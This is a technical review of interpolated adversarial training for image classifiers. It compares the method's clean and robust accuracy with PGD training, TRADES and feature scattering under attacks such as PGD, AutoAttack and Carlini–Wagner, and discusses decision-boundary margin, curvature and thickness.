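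| | PGD training | 93.86% | 70.90% | 53.03% | 46.53% |
| | IAT with mixup | 96.53% | 77.92% | 54.26% | 41.60% |
| | IAT with Manifold Mixup | 96.62% | 77.70% | 57.39% | 47.21% |
| SVHN, PreActResNet18 | Ordinary | 96.53% | 49.27% | 3.63% | 1.39% |
| | PGD training | 94.73% | 73.22% | 53.00% | 45.60% |
| | IAT with mixup | 96.37% | 76.43% | 52.31% | 45.38% |
| | IAT with Manifold Mixup | 96.39% | 75.05% | 53.38% | 45.87% |

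IAT gives higher clean accuracy than PGD training in every case, and its two versions, which differ in how they mix examples, are never more than 0.2 points apart. On SVHN, IAT recovers roughly nine-tenths of the clean accuracy lost under PGD training, with either network. For PreActResNet18 on CIFAR-10, it recovers just under half, leaving clean accuracy more than four points below that of ordinary training.

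Network size alone can't explain this, because PreActResNet18 does well on SVHN, where the classes are easier to tell apart. Size may still contribute, since the network may be too small to fit both the attacked images and the blends. Lamb and colleagues also write that PGD training reduces clean accuracy especially in small networks, but their results support this only weakly. On CIFAR-10, the small network loses 8.2 points and the wide one loses 7.9, while on SVHN the small network loses less, 1.8 points against 3.1.

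### Robust accuracy is a mixed picture

The experiments compare IAT with PGD training in eight settings, which combine two datasets, two networks and two forms of mixing. This table shows how far IAT is ahead or behind across them.

| Test | IAT minus PGD training, in points | Comparisons in which IAT is ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | +1.6 to +5.9 | 8 of 8 |
| FGSM | +1.8 to +8.0 | 8 of 8 |
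| PGD-7 | −0.7 to +4.4 | 7 of 8 |
| PGD-20 | −4.9 to +0.7 | 2 of 8 |

Under PGD-20, the strongest of these attacks, IAT is usually slightly less accurate. Its two small gains both come from Manifold Mixup on SVHN. Seven of the eight differences are smaller than one point, which fits Lamb and colleagues' summary that robustness stays "at the same level".

The eighth comparison is an exception to the summary. On SVHN with WideResNet28-10, IAT with mixup has 41.6% accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 46.5% for PGD training. The reported spreads are about half a point, so this gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Under PGD-7, the same IAT network is 1.2 points ahead. Increasing the attack from 7 to 20 steps lowers its accuracy by 12.7 points, compared with 6.5 for the PGD-trained network.

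PGD-7 also generated the training images, so this network's robustness may depend partly on the attack stopping after seven steps. The fall is hard to attribute to SVHN or to mixup in general, because PreActResNet18 trained on SVHN with mixup stays within a quarter of a point of its baseline. With Manifold Mixup, the wide network reaches 47.2%. According to the caption for these results, IAT improves both clean accuracy and robustness on SVHN. This holds for Manifold Mixup under all three attacks, but mixup improves robustness only under the two weaker ones.

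These results give a reason to prefer the Manifold Mixup version over the mixup version. Its PGD-20 accuracy on CIFAR-10 is at most 0.3 points lower, and it avoids the one large loss on SVHN. Lamb and colleagues also ran longer attacks and AutoAttack, which test robustness more severely.

### Results from another group

Pang and colleagues trained an IAT network for their work on mixing at test time. They used a 50-layer residual network, equal numbers of clean and attacked images, and PGD-10 instead of PGD-7 during training. The network's accuracy on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images was 89.7% without an attack and 46.7% under PGD-10 at epsilon 8. This is good evidence that others can reproduce IAT's combination of high clean accuracy and robustness, though the clean accuracy is closer to that of Lamb and colleagues' small network than that of their wide one.

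The evidence for a gain over PGD training is weaker, because the paper's tables have no result for PGD training by itself. The closest comparison adds the paper's test-time mixing to both methods. The IAT network had 84.2% clean accuracy and 64.5% accuracy under PGD-10, compared with 81.2% and 56.2% for the PGD-trained network. However, the attacker did not know about the mixing, which inflates the robust accuracy of both networks. Test-time mixing should also suit a network trained on blended examples, so much of IAT's eight-point lead under attack may come from the mixing.

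### The CIFAR-100 anomaly

Lamb and colleagues' robustness figures for WideResNet28-10 on CIFAR-100 warrant more caution. The ordinarily trained network has an implausible 20% accuracy under PGD-20, almost the same as the PGD-trained network. Taken literally, this would mean that PGD training added little or no robustness.

The attack did work on the wide network trained with mixup alone. That network's 6.2% accuracy is close to the 5.5% that Pang and colleagues measured under PGD-10 for their mixup network on CIFAR-100, so the ordinary network's figure is the suspicious one. The attack may have failed on the ordinary network, or the figure may be a mistake.

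The PGD-trained network's 20% looks low as well. *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (2025), which proposes a different method, reports 59.3% clean accuracy and 28.1% accuracy under PGD-20 for a PGD-trained CIFAR-100 model. A different network or training schedule could explain the gap, as could robust overfitting, in which robust test accuracy falls late in training unless training is stopped early.

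The PGD-20 results for this network therefore can't show how much robustness PGD training or IAT adds on CIFAR-100. They can help compare the two defences only if the attack worked equally well on both. The ordinary network's result is a reason to check that with a different attack. Clean accuracy is unaffected because measuring it involves no attack.

The CIFAR-100 results for Pang and colleagues' IAT network are more believable, with 64.7% clean accuracy and 26.6% accuracy under PGD-10. The network is about five points more accurate on clean images and slightly less robust than the PGD-trained model in *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification*. This resembles the pattern on CIFAR-10, although the comparison is rough because the two groups trained and attacked their models differently.

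### How the paper changed

Lamb and colleagues posted seven versions of the paper between June 2019 and October 2022, and differences among the early ones can confuse readers who look up the results. Pang and colleagues cite the paper under a title ending "without sacrificing accuracy". By August 2019, the title ended "without Sacrificing Too Much Accuracy", which fits the results better because IAT is less accurate on clean images than ordinary training in every comparison on CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

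The main figures in the abstract also changed, so numbers quoted from the first version do not match those given here. The August 2019 version already has the current figures for clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, which are 95.57% with ordinary training, 87.68% with PGD training and 93.55% with IAT. The abstract of the workshop paper published later that year has the same figures. The CIFAR-10 and SVHN results stayed the same in the 2022 version, which added CIFAR-100, AutoAttack, experiments with unequal weights for the clean and adversarial losses, and a mathematical analysis of the method.

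## Does the robustness hold under stronger attacks?

Under stronger attacks, IAT keeps most but not all of the robustness of PGD training. On CIFAR-10, a PreActResNet18 trained with IAT had 33.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 37.4% for one trained with PGD. Three other groups also found IAT less robust, by three to eleven points on small networks and by more on wide ones. But IAT does better than PGD training against some attacks that neither method trains on.

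### Checks for gradient masking

IAT could look robust only because its gradients keep PGD from finding effective adversarial examples, so Lamb and colleagues checked for signs of this problem, called gradient masking. In all their experiments, PGD was a stronger attack than FGSM on IAT networks.

They also compared white-box attacks, in which the attacker can compute the network's gradients, with transfer attacks, in which the attacker makes adversarial examples for a different network and tries them on the target. A white-box attacker could use the same examples, so if a white-box attack does worse than a transfer attack, it must be using the gradients poorly.

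This table gives the accuracy of PreActResNet18 on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD with an epsilon of 5. The white-box results are in bold.

| Network under attack | Examples made for PGD training | Examples made for IAT with mixup | Examples made for IAT with Manifold Mixup |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | **56.32%** | 71.90% | 70.79% |
| IAT with mixup | 74.98% | **54.97%** | 71.15% |
| IAT with Manifold Mixup | 73.16% | 73.30% | **56.77%** |

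The white-box attack lowers accuracy by at least 14 points more than any transfer attack. The smallest gap is about 7 points at an epsilon of 2 and 26 points at an epsilon of 10. Lamb and colleagues conclude that IAT does not suffer from gradient masking.

That conclusion is too strong, because the check can expose severe masking but can't rule out a milder form. Transfer attacks are often weak, so a white-box attack can beat them and still miss many adversarial examples. Croce and Hein's tests of published defences include a similar case. One CIFAR-10 network had 56.6% accuracy under their improved PGD with the cross-entropy loss, and 61.3% under a random search that uses no gradients. The gradient attack was stronger, as it should be, yet accuracy under the full AutoAttack was only 34.2%.

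Another sign of masking is that PGD fails even when epsilon is very large. With an epsilon of 128, an attacker could turn every image into the same uniform grey, so a working attack must eventually defeat any classifier. At an epsilon of 50, PGD reduced the accuracy of both versions of IAT to zero. This check is also lenient, because adversarial examples are so plentiful at that size that even poor gradients may lead PGD to one.

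### Larger changes and longer attacks

The experiments with different epsilons also show where IAT is stronger and weaker than PGD training. These are the accuracies of PreActResNet18 on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD.

| Epsilon | PGD training | IAT with mixup | IAT with Manifold Mixup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.56% | 82.10% | 81.76% |
| 2 | 71.46% | 74.43% | 74.29% |
| 5 | 56.32% | 54.97% | 56.77% |
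| 10 | 25.34% | 21.51% | 22.95% |
| 15 | 7.57% | 6.27% | 6.69% |
| 20 | 1.47% | 1.46% | 1.33% |

IAT leads PGD training by about four points on clean images and keeps most of that lead against very small changes. But as epsilon grows from 1 to 10, IAT with mixup loses 60.6 points of accuracy, while PGD training loses 53.2. Many of the extra images that IAT classifies correctly are therefore easy to attack, and it misclassifies them at larger epsilons.

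Lamb and colleagues also varied the number of steps, keeping epsilon at 5.

| Steps | PGD training | IAT with mixup | IAT with Manifold Mixup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 57.65% | 58.71% | 59.26% |
| 10 | 56.56% | 55.77% | 57.28% |
| 20 | 56.32% | 54.97% | 56.77% |
| 100 | 56.20% | 54.58% | 56.49% |
| 1,000 | 56.17% | 54.44% | 56.40% |

IAT with mixup is 1.1 points ahead of PGD training against a 5-step attack, but it is already behind at 10 steps and trails by 1.7 points at 1,000. Manifold Mixup also loses more accuracy than PGD training as the attack gets longer, but it starts further ahead and ends up level.

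Lamb and colleagues point out that robustness declines only slightly with more PGD steps and hardly changes between 100 and 1,000. This is reassuring, but it doesn't show that PGD has found the worst images, since PGD with a fixed step size tends to level off whether or not it has found them.

An epsilon of 5 is also smaller than the 8 used in training. At an epsilon of 8, the accuracy of Pang and colleagues' IAT network fell from 46.7% under PGD-10 to 43.5% under PGD-50 and 42.5% under PGD-200. This 4.2-point drop is close to the one Lamb and colleagues found for mixup at an epsilon of 5. Without a matching result for PGD training, we can't tell whether IAT lost more accuracy than PGD training would have.

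Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, made that comparison. They considered PGD-20, the attack used in the evidence for IAT, too weak, and trained their own version of IAT. Their attacks had an epsilon of 8 and started from several random points. An image counted as robust only if the attack failed from every starting point.

| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 | PGD-100 | PGD-1000 |
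|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | PGD training | 83.20% | 43.79% | 42.30% | 42.36% |
| | IAT | 89.47% | 42.60% | 38.42% | 38.49% |
| WideResNet32-10 | PGD training | 86.85% | 46.86% | 44.82% | 44.84% |
| | IAT | 92.57% | 45.01% | 36.60% | 36.44% |

The two methods are less than two points apart under PGD-10. Under PGD-1000, IAT is 3.9 points behind on the small network and 8.4 points behind on the wide one. (The 1,000-step attack used two starting points instead of five, which probably explains why it is sometimes very slightly weaker than PGD-100.)

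Balaji and colleagues trained their baseline only on attacked images. Adding clean images to the training batches can reduce robustness on its own, so mixing may not explain the whole gap. But the clean images wouldn't explain why IAT loses so much more when the attack gets longer, unless they also make networks more sensitive to the number of steps.

### AutoAttack

AutoAttack is a harder test mainly because it includes attacks that don't depend on the cross-entropy loss. One of its two versions of PGD uses a loss that Croce and Hein designed for the purpose, the difference of logits ratio (DLR). Logits are a network's class scores. If s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the three highest scores and the image is correctly classified, the loss is

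DLR = −(s₁ − s₂) / (s₁ − s₃)

Suppose the scores are 10 for cat, 4 for dog and 1 for ship. The loss is then −6/9, or about −0.67, and the attack can raise it by bringing the dog score closer to the cat score. If the network multiplied all its scores by 100, its decisions and the DLR loss would stay the same. But the probability of cat would round to exactly 1, and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss would vanish.

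AutoAttack also targets the nine highest-scoring wrong classes one at a time, which on CIFAR-10 covers every wrong class. This matters a lot for some defences, because the wrong class that looks closest at first is not the easiest to reach.

Lamb and colleagues ran AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 in two forms. One has the usual limit on the change to each pixel, and the other limits the Euclidean distance between the original and attacked images. The clean accuracies they report alongside these tests match those for PreActResNet18 and IAT with mixup.

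| Attack | PGD training | IAT with mixup |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-20, epsilon 8 | 39.00% | 38.38% |
| AutoAttack, per-pixel limit | 37.44% | 33.65% |
| AutoAttack, Euclidean limit | 56.10% | 58.43% |

If epsilon is 8 in both tests, replacing PGD-20 with AutoAttack under the per-pixel limit lowers the accuracy of PGD training by 1.6 points and that of IAT by 4.7, so the gap between them grows from 0.6 points to 3.8. Lamb and colleagues describe this as a slight increase in error. The 3.8-point gap is nearly as large as the four points of clean accuracy that IAT gains on the same network.

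Under the Euclidean limit, IAT is 2.3 points ahead of PGD training. Neither method trains on such attacks. Croce and Hein set this limit at 0.5 for CIFAR-10, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. If the change is spread evenly over all 3,072 values, each can move by only about 2.3 on the usual 255 scale. An attacker may concentrate the change on fewer pixels, but if Lamb and colleagues used the same limit, the attack is in some ways similar to one with a small epsilon. IAT also leads PGD training by three points at an epsilon of 2, so its higher clean accuracy may account for both results.

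### The Carlini–Wagner attack

The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that makes a network give the wrong answer. Like DLR, its loss compares the scores directly, but uses the plain difference between the highest wrong score and the correct one. Lamb and colleagues used an untargeted version, in which any wrong class will do, and a targeted version, which aims at a particular wrong class.

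| Carlini–Wagner attack | Baseline | IAT |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 65.58% | 71.39% |
| Targeted | 66.63% | 70.47% |

IAT leads by 5.8 points in one test and 3.8 in the other, but this is weak evidence that it withstands strong attacks. Lamb and colleagues don't state the size of the attack, and accuracies around 70% are about what these networks had under PGD at an epsilon of 2, where IAT was already ahead.

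IAT had slightly higher accuracy under the untargeted attack than under the targeted one. This is unexpected, because every targeted success also counts as an untargeted success, so an untargeted attack should succeed at least as often. If the two versions had the same settings, the untargeted attack must have missed some adversarial examples.

In *Guided Interpolation for Adversarial Training*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) ran a 30-step Carlini–Wagner attack on CIFAR-10 with a stated epsilon of 8. A ResNet-18 had 41.9% accuracy with IAT and 49.9% with PGD training, and a WideResNet32-10 had 49.5% and 53.7%. IAT's lead under the Carlini–Wagner attack therefore doesn't hold at the epsilon used in the other experiments.

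### TRADES and feature scattering

Lamb and colleagues also compared IAT with two other methods from 2019 that change adversarial training. TRADES, which separates ordinary error from boundary error, minimises

L = CE( f(x), y ) + β · KL( f(x) ‖ f(x′) )

Here CE is the cross-entropy loss on the clean image x, and x′ is the attacked image. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the network's probabilities differ between the two images. The first term penalizes wrong answers on the clean image, and the second penalizes changes in the answer after the attack, whether or not the original answer was correct. A larger β gives more weight to robustness. Many experiments use β = 6.

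Feature scattering, by Haichao Zhang and Jianyu Wang, changes the attack used in training. The new attack alters a whole batch of images at once, without using the labels, to move the network's outputs as far as possible from those for the clean batch. The network then trains on the altered images.

| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD-7 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 85.88% | 42.24% | 37.44% |
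| IAT with mixup | 89.88% | 44.57% | 33.65% |
| Feature scattering | 89.51% | 50.52% | 32.66% |
| TRADES | 72.50% | 44.98% | 40.35% |

PGD-7 results are a poor guide to how these methods rank under AutoAttack. Feature scattering (FSAT) is almost six points ahead of IAT under PGD-7 but one point behind it under AutoAttack. TRADES and IAT differ by 0.4 points under PGD-7 but by 6.7 under AutoAttack. Lamb and colleagues conclude that IAT is about as robust as "state-of-the-art methods, such as FSAT and TRADES".

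The comparison with feature scattering is fair, but matching it under AutoAttack is weak evidence of robustness, because feature scattering is much less robust than it first appeared. Croce and Hein tested its published CIFAR-10 model and found a robust accuracy of 36.6% under AutoAttack, compared with the reported 60.6%. Even their improved PGD with the cross-entropy loss left accuracy at 64.4%, while the targeted attack with the DLR loss reduced it to 37.3%.

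The TRADES result has the opposite problem, because its clean accuracy of 72.5% is far below what others obtain with TRADES. Chen and colleagues' ResNet-18 reached 81.3% on clean images and 48.5% under AutoAttack, and the published wide network that Croce and Hein tested reached 84.9% and 53.1%. The TRADES model in this comparison was probably badly tuned or trained for too long, so a well-trained one would beat IAT by much more in robustness and trail it by less in clean accuracy.

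### AutoAttack tests by other groups

Chen and colleagues also ran AutoAttack on IAT, as did Lau, Liu and colleagues (2021) in *Interpolated Joint Space Adversarial Training for Robust and Generalizable Defenses*. Both groups were comparing IAT with new methods of their own, so they had less reason than its inventors to tune it carefully. This table shows their CIFAR-10 results at an epsilon of 8. For Chen and colleagues, it uses the best checkpoint from training rather than the last.

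| Test | Training | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lau and colleagues, ResNet-18 | PGD training | 84.15% | 49.85% | 44.71% |
| | IAT | 86.45% | 47.88% | 41.27% |
| Chen and colleagues, ResNet-18 | PGD training | 81.72% | 51.05% | 47.25% |
| | IAT | 90.61% | 41.11% | 36.43% |
| Chen and colleagues, WideResNet32-10 | PGD training | 86.73% | 53.66% | 50.96% |
| | IAT | 95.79% | 50.85% | 11.51% |

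On ResNet-18, larger gains in clean accuracy from IAT came with larger losses in robustness. Lau and colleagues' network gained 2.3 points on clean images and lost 3.4 under AutoAttack, while Chen and colleagues' gained 8.9 and lost 10.8. Lau and colleagues mixed images with α = 0.1, so most of their blends were close to single images and their version of IAT was closer to PGD training. Both groups' PGD-trained baselines also learned only from attacked images. As in Balaji and colleagues' tests, some of the loss may therefore come from IAT's clean images rather than from mixing. Lamb and colleagues' comparison doesn't have this problem, and it still has a gap of 3.8 points.

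The wide network, by contrast, loses nearly all its robustness under AutoAttack. Its clean accuracy is nine points higher than with PGD training, and its accuracy under PGD-20 is only three points lower. By the end of training, clean accuracy had risen to 96.6%, about the same as for mixup without adversarial training. Accuracy under PGD-20 was still 47.4%, but accuracy under AutoAttack had fallen to 3.9%. A gap of more than 40 points between the two attacks is a clear sign of gradient masking.

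One network is not enough to show that IAT always does this. Balaji and colleagues' wide network kept 36.4% accuracy under PGD-1000. Lamb and colleagues' wide network had 93.6% clean accuracy, without the suspicious rise towards the clean accuracy of undefended mixup. Chen and colleagues may have trained with settings poorly suited to IAT.

Still, IAT's robustness is less certain on WideResNet28-10 than on the smaller PreActResNet18. The wide network produced IAT's best-known figures, 93.6% on clean images and 45.1% under PGD-20, but Lamb and colleagues ran their transfer attacks, long attacks and AutoAttack on the small one. Both outside tests of wide networks found larger losses than on small ones, and on SVHN, Lamb and colleagues' own wide network with mixup had an unusually large drop in accuracy between PGD-7 and PGD-20.

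### Attacks that neither method trains on

IAT often does better than PGD training against attacks that aren't bound by a per-pixel limit. Lau and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 networks with three such attacks. The elastic attack warps an image, the JPEG attack changes its compressed form, and the third limits the Euclidean distance between the original and altered images.

| Attack | PGD training | IAT | TRADES |
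|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic | 45.16% | 59.09% | 54.73% |
| JPEG | 26.71% | 31.15% | 32.55% |
| Euclidean | 18.75% | 22.97% | 22.72% |

IAT leads PGD training by 4 to 14 points in all three tests but by only 2.3 points on clean images, so higher clean accuracy can't fully explain its robustness lead. The Euclidean result agrees with Lamb and colleagues' AutoAttack result. This attack reduces PGD training's accuracy to 18.8%, so IAT's Euclidean advantage is not confined to mild attacks.

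Lau and colleagues also used ImageNet photographs that an image generator had reproduced. On clean images, a 50-layer residual network was 76.8% accurate with IAT and 73.3% with PGD training. IAT also led by 0.6 to 7.3 points under all six attacks of unfamiliar kinds, which included artificial fog and snow. Under PGD-50 with the per-pixel limit, IAT was 1.3 points behind.

These attacks are less standardised than AutoAttack, and stronger versions might change the order. The results still suggest that IAT loses some resistance to the attack used in training and gains some resistance to others, which may be worthwhile when the kind of attack is unknown.

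### Mixup inference

Pang and colleagues tried to get more robustness out of IAT by also mixing images when the network is in use. Their method, mixup inference, averages the network's predictions over several blends of the image with random clean ones. If x is the image to be classified and xₛ is a clean image, each blend is

x̃ = λx + (1 − λ)xₛ

The version that worked best with IAT uses λ = 0.6 and clean images from any class except the one the network first predicted.

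Suppose the input is an ordinary photograph of a cat, which the network classifies correctly. The clean images blended with it then come from the other nine classes. A network that changes its probabilities linearly between images, as mixup encourages, gives cat a probability of 0.6 in every blend. The remaining 0.4 is spread over the other nine classes, about 0.04 each on average, so cat still has the highest probability.

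Now suppose an attacker has altered the photograph and the network's first prediction is dog. None of the clean images shows a dog, so only the attack can raise the probability of dog. The attack is also weaker than before, because perturbation shrinkage reduces the attacker's changes to 0.6 of their original size, and because they now act on a different image from the one the attacker computed them for.

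The method raised the accuracy of Pang and colleagues' IAT network under PGD-200 from 42.5% to 63.3% when the attacker knew nothing about the mixing. Accuracy was still roughly 57% under an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen published defences they examined, including mixup inference. They were suspicious that Pang and colleagues' adaptive attack did little better than one that ignored the mixing, since knowing about a defence should help an attacker considerably. Their own attack accounted for the mixing throughout and reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 43.9% at an epsilon of 8.

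That is within two points of the IAT network's 42.5% without test-time mixing, so mixup inference adds almost no robustness against an informed attacker and lowers clean accuracy by 5.5 points. The result isn't evidence against IAT itself. It also doesn't confirm the 42.5%, because Tramèr and colleagues used that figure as their baseline and directed their attack at the mixing.

### How much of the claim survives

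Lamb et al.'s statement that IAT keeps robustness "at the same level" fits their results under PGD with up to 20 steps fairly well, but it doesn't hold for AutoAttack with the per-pixel limit. On small networks, IAT kept about nine-tenths of the robust accuracy of PGD training in the strongest tests by Lamb et al., Lau et al. and Balaji et al., and about three-quarters in those by Chen et al. For wide networks, the results from other groups are 81% and 23%, too far apart to support a general figure.

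Whether IAT improves on PGD training then depends on how much clean accuracy matters relative to robustness. *Robust Alignment* ranks methods by the mean of clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack. On this measure, Lamb and colleagues' small network scores 61.8 with IAT and 61.7 with PGD training. In Lau and colleagues' tests, IAT scores 63.9, PGD training 64.4 and TRADES 65.9. Chen and colleagues' ResNet-18 scores 63.5 with IAT and 64.5 with PGD training. Compared with PGD training, IAT gains roughly one point of clean accuracy for each point of robustness it loses.

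PGD training can similarly trade robustness for clean accuracy without any mixing. Balaji and colleagues trained networks with epsilons from 1 to 8 and found that a smaller training epsilon gives higher clean accuracy and lower robustness. A stricter test of IAT would compare it under AutoAttack with PGD training at the epsilon that gives the same clean accuracy.

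## What does interpolated adversarial training do to decision boundaries?

IAT probably keeps the decision boundary about as far from most images as PGD training does, and makes the network's confidence change more gradually from one image to another. The evidence is indirect and comes from separate studies of adversarial training and mixup, and from IAT's accuracy under different attacks. Lamb and colleagues did not measure decision boundaries, and no later study appears to have measured them in a network trained on mixed adversarial examples.

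### Four properties of a boundary

A boundary's position matters most for robustness. An image's margin is its distance from the nearest boundary, which Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues describe as the size of the smallest change an attacker must make to give the image another label.

Curvature is how much the boundary bends. It is hard to picture in 3,072 dimensions, so researchers often plot a two-dimensional cross-section. They choose two directions, move the image along both, and colour each point of the plane by its predicted class. The same boundary can look sharply curved in one plane and almost flat in another, so a few plots are weak evidence of its overall curvature.

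Thickness describes the zone around the boundary, because the boundary itself, where two classes tie, has no width. On either side, the network's confidence may rise from 50% to 90% over a short distance (a thin boundary) or a long one (a thick boundary).

Tilt is the angle between the decision boundary and the boundary that would have the widest margin on the same data. A strongly tilted boundary can pass very close to the images even when the two classes are far apart.

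### Adversarial training moves boundaries away and flattens them

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, fine-tuned ordinarily trained ResNet-18 networks on adversarial examples, for 20 passes through the data on CIFAR-10 and 10 on SVHN. The examples came from DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly makes a linear approximation of the network and steps to the approximate boundary until the label changes. In cross-sections, the decision boundary was flatter and farther from the image after fine-tuning.

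The team also measured the curvature of the loss numerically. This curvature is relevant to the boundary, which is nearly flat where the loss is nearly linear. They used the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the pixels. Each of its 3,072 eigenvalues measures how much the loss bends in one direction. The eigenvalues, averaged over 100 test images, shrank greatly after fine-tuning.

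A simple formula shows why bending matters. Suppose the loss has to rise by *c* before the label changes, and that along the direction of attack it has slope *g* and curvature *ν*. If the loss is quadratic, the distance to the boundary is

r = (g / ν) × ( √(1 + 2νc / g²) − 1 )

If the slope is 1 and the loss must rise by 1, the distance approaches 1 as the curvature approaches 0. It is 0.5 when the curvature is 4 and 0.33 when the curvature is 12. The loss and its slope at the image are the same in all three cases, but a loss that curves upwards more sharply reaches the threshold sooner. In many dimensions, the formula gives only a lower bound on the distance, and a similar formula gives an upper bound. The two bounds are equal if the loss rises fastest in the direction in which it curves most. In the CIFAR-10 network, the cosine of the angle between these directions was 0.43 before fine-tuning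 and 0.90 after.

Flattening might still be a side effect of adversarial training rather than the source of its robustness. To test this, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained networks with a curvature penalty instead of adversarial examples, a method they call CURE. This table gives their CIFAR-10 results for an attack with an epsilon of 8.

| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
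| ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 94.9% | 0.0% |
| | CURE | 81.2% | 36.3% |
| | Adversarial training | 79.4% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet28-10 | Ordinary | 94.6% | 0.0% |
| | CURE | 83.1% | 41.4% |
| | Adversarial training | 87.3% | 45.8% |

Penalising curvature alone gave more than four-fifths of the robust accuracy of adversarial training, which is good evidence that flatness accounts for much of the robustness. The penalty also greatly reduced clean accuracy.

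*Adversarial Training May Be a Double-Edged Sword* (Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Dai, 2021) comes closer to PGD training from scratch than fine-tuning on DeepFool examples does. It compares two 50-layer residual networks on ImageNet, one trained ordinarily and the other trained adversarially by the method of Mądry and colleagues. On 1,000 images, DeepFool needed changes with a Euclidean length of 0.209 to fool the ordinary network and 3.618 to fool the robust one, about 17 times as much. Yet it took fewer steps on the robust network, with a median of 2 rather than 4 and a maximum of 4 rather than 15. DeepFool finishes sooner when its linear approximation is accurate, so the robust network's boundary was farther away but easier to find.

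That flatness can help attackers who see only the predicted label. They have to estimate the boundary's direction by trying many inputs, which is easier if the boundary hardly bends. GeoDA, an attack that assumes a flat boundary, did about as well as a competing attack on the ordinary network and clearly better on the robust one. Adversarial training still made such attacks harder, but by less than the factor of 17 for DeepFool.

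A larger margin can also reduce clean accuracy. *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022) argues that adversarial training pushes the boundary farther than robustness requires in the directions that attacks use. With a larger training epsilon, more of the attacked images, especially those near the boundary, end up among natural images of another class. This could plausibly explain the lost accuracy, but the paper presents it only as a possible cause. It proposes fine-tuning the robust network to move its boundary towards that of an ordinary network.

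### What mixup changes between images

Mixup trains the network to change its probabilities steadily along the line from one image to another. A network trained without mixup can assign cat a probability near 1 for most of the way from a cat photograph to a ship photograph, then switch abruptly, and its loss on the two photographs will be just as low. Mixup therefore favours a boundary in the middle of the line, with a gradual change on both sides.

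Random blends sample only a few points on each line between two examples. Bunk and colleagues instead use PGD to search for the points where the network's probabilities differ most from the blended labels.

In a simple setting, mixup finds a better boundary than ordinary training does with the same data. Oh and Yun (2023) proved this in *Provable Benefit of Mixup for Finding Optimal Decision Boundaries* for a linear classifier and two classes with Gaussian distributions of the same shape, centred on opposite sides of the origin. Here the optimal boundary is the one with the highest accuracy on new, unattacked examples. A constant, κ, measures how well separated the classes are. The larger κ is, the less each class varies around its centre.

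When classes are well separated, the training examples are easier to classify but the optimal boundary is harder to find, because hardly any examples lie near it and many different boundaries fit the data perfectly. Oh and Yun proved that the number of examples ordinary training needs to get close to the optimum grows exponentially with κ. For mixup, a number that grows with κ² is enough. Blends of the two classes fall in the empty region between them, where they help locate the boundary.

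The theory agreed with the results of 500 runs, each using 500 fresh training examples. Ordinary training and mixup both found nearly the optimal direction when κ was 0.5, but only mixup came close when κ was 2.

However, the optimal boundary for clean examples need not be the most robust one. Suppose the class centres are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the first and second coordinates have variances of 1 and 0.25. The optimal boundary gives the second coordinate four times the weight of the first, because the second is less noisy. A boundary at right angles to the line between the centres weights both coordinates equally. Ordinary training tends towards this boundary when the classes are well separated and examples are few. The accuracies of the two boundaries under attacks of different Euclidean sizes are as follows.

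| Size of attack | Optimal boundary for clean examples | Boundary at right angles to the centre line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 98.7% | 96.3% |
| 0.5 | 90.6% | 87.6% |
| 1 | 65.2% | 70.0% |

The boundary that is best for clean examples passes closer to the class centres, at a distance of 1.21 instead of 1.41. It is therefore more accurate when there is no attack or a small one, but less accurate when the attack is large.

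Mixup doesn't always make boundaries straighter. Oh and Yun trained a small network on two-dimensional data whose optimal boundary is a wave. When the classes were well separated, ordinary training produced a nearly straight boundary, while mixup kept the wave but slightly reduced its height. Mixup encourages confidence to change linearly along the lines between examples, but the boundary across those lines can still curve.

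Nobody can compute the optimal boundary for CIFAR-10, so Oh and Yun used PGD to estimate how much an image must change before the network classifies it differently. For both VGG19 and ResNet18, mixup tended to put the boundary farther from the data than ordinary training did. The difference must be too small to matter against an epsilon of 8, because PGD-20 still fools nearly every network trained with mixup alone. It may also be smaller than the estimates suggest, because PGD doesn't necessarily find the nearest point across the boundary and mixup makes gradients less useful to simple attacks.

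### Boundary thickness

Yang, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models*, turned the idea of a gradual change into a measurement. They take two points, xᵣ and xₛ, to which the network assigns classes *i* and *j*, and follow the straight line between them. At each point on the line, the confidence gap is

g(x) = p(class i) − p(class j)

Thickness is the length of the part of the line on which this gap lies between two chosen levels, α and β, averaged over many pairs of points:

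Θ = average of ‖xᵣ − xₛ‖ × (share of the line on which α < g(x) < β)

In most of their experiments, xᵣ is a training image, xₛ is an adversarial example made from it, and the levels are 0 and 0.75. They evaluate the network at 128 evenly spaced points on each line. For example, if the ends are 1.0 apart and the gap is between 0 and 0.75 at 48 of the points, the thickness for that line is 0.375.

The measurement equals the margin, which is the distance to the boundary, when xₛ is the nearest point on the boundary and the levels are 0 and 1, because the whole line then counts. With an upper level of 0.75, the measurement leaves out the part of the line where the network is very confident.

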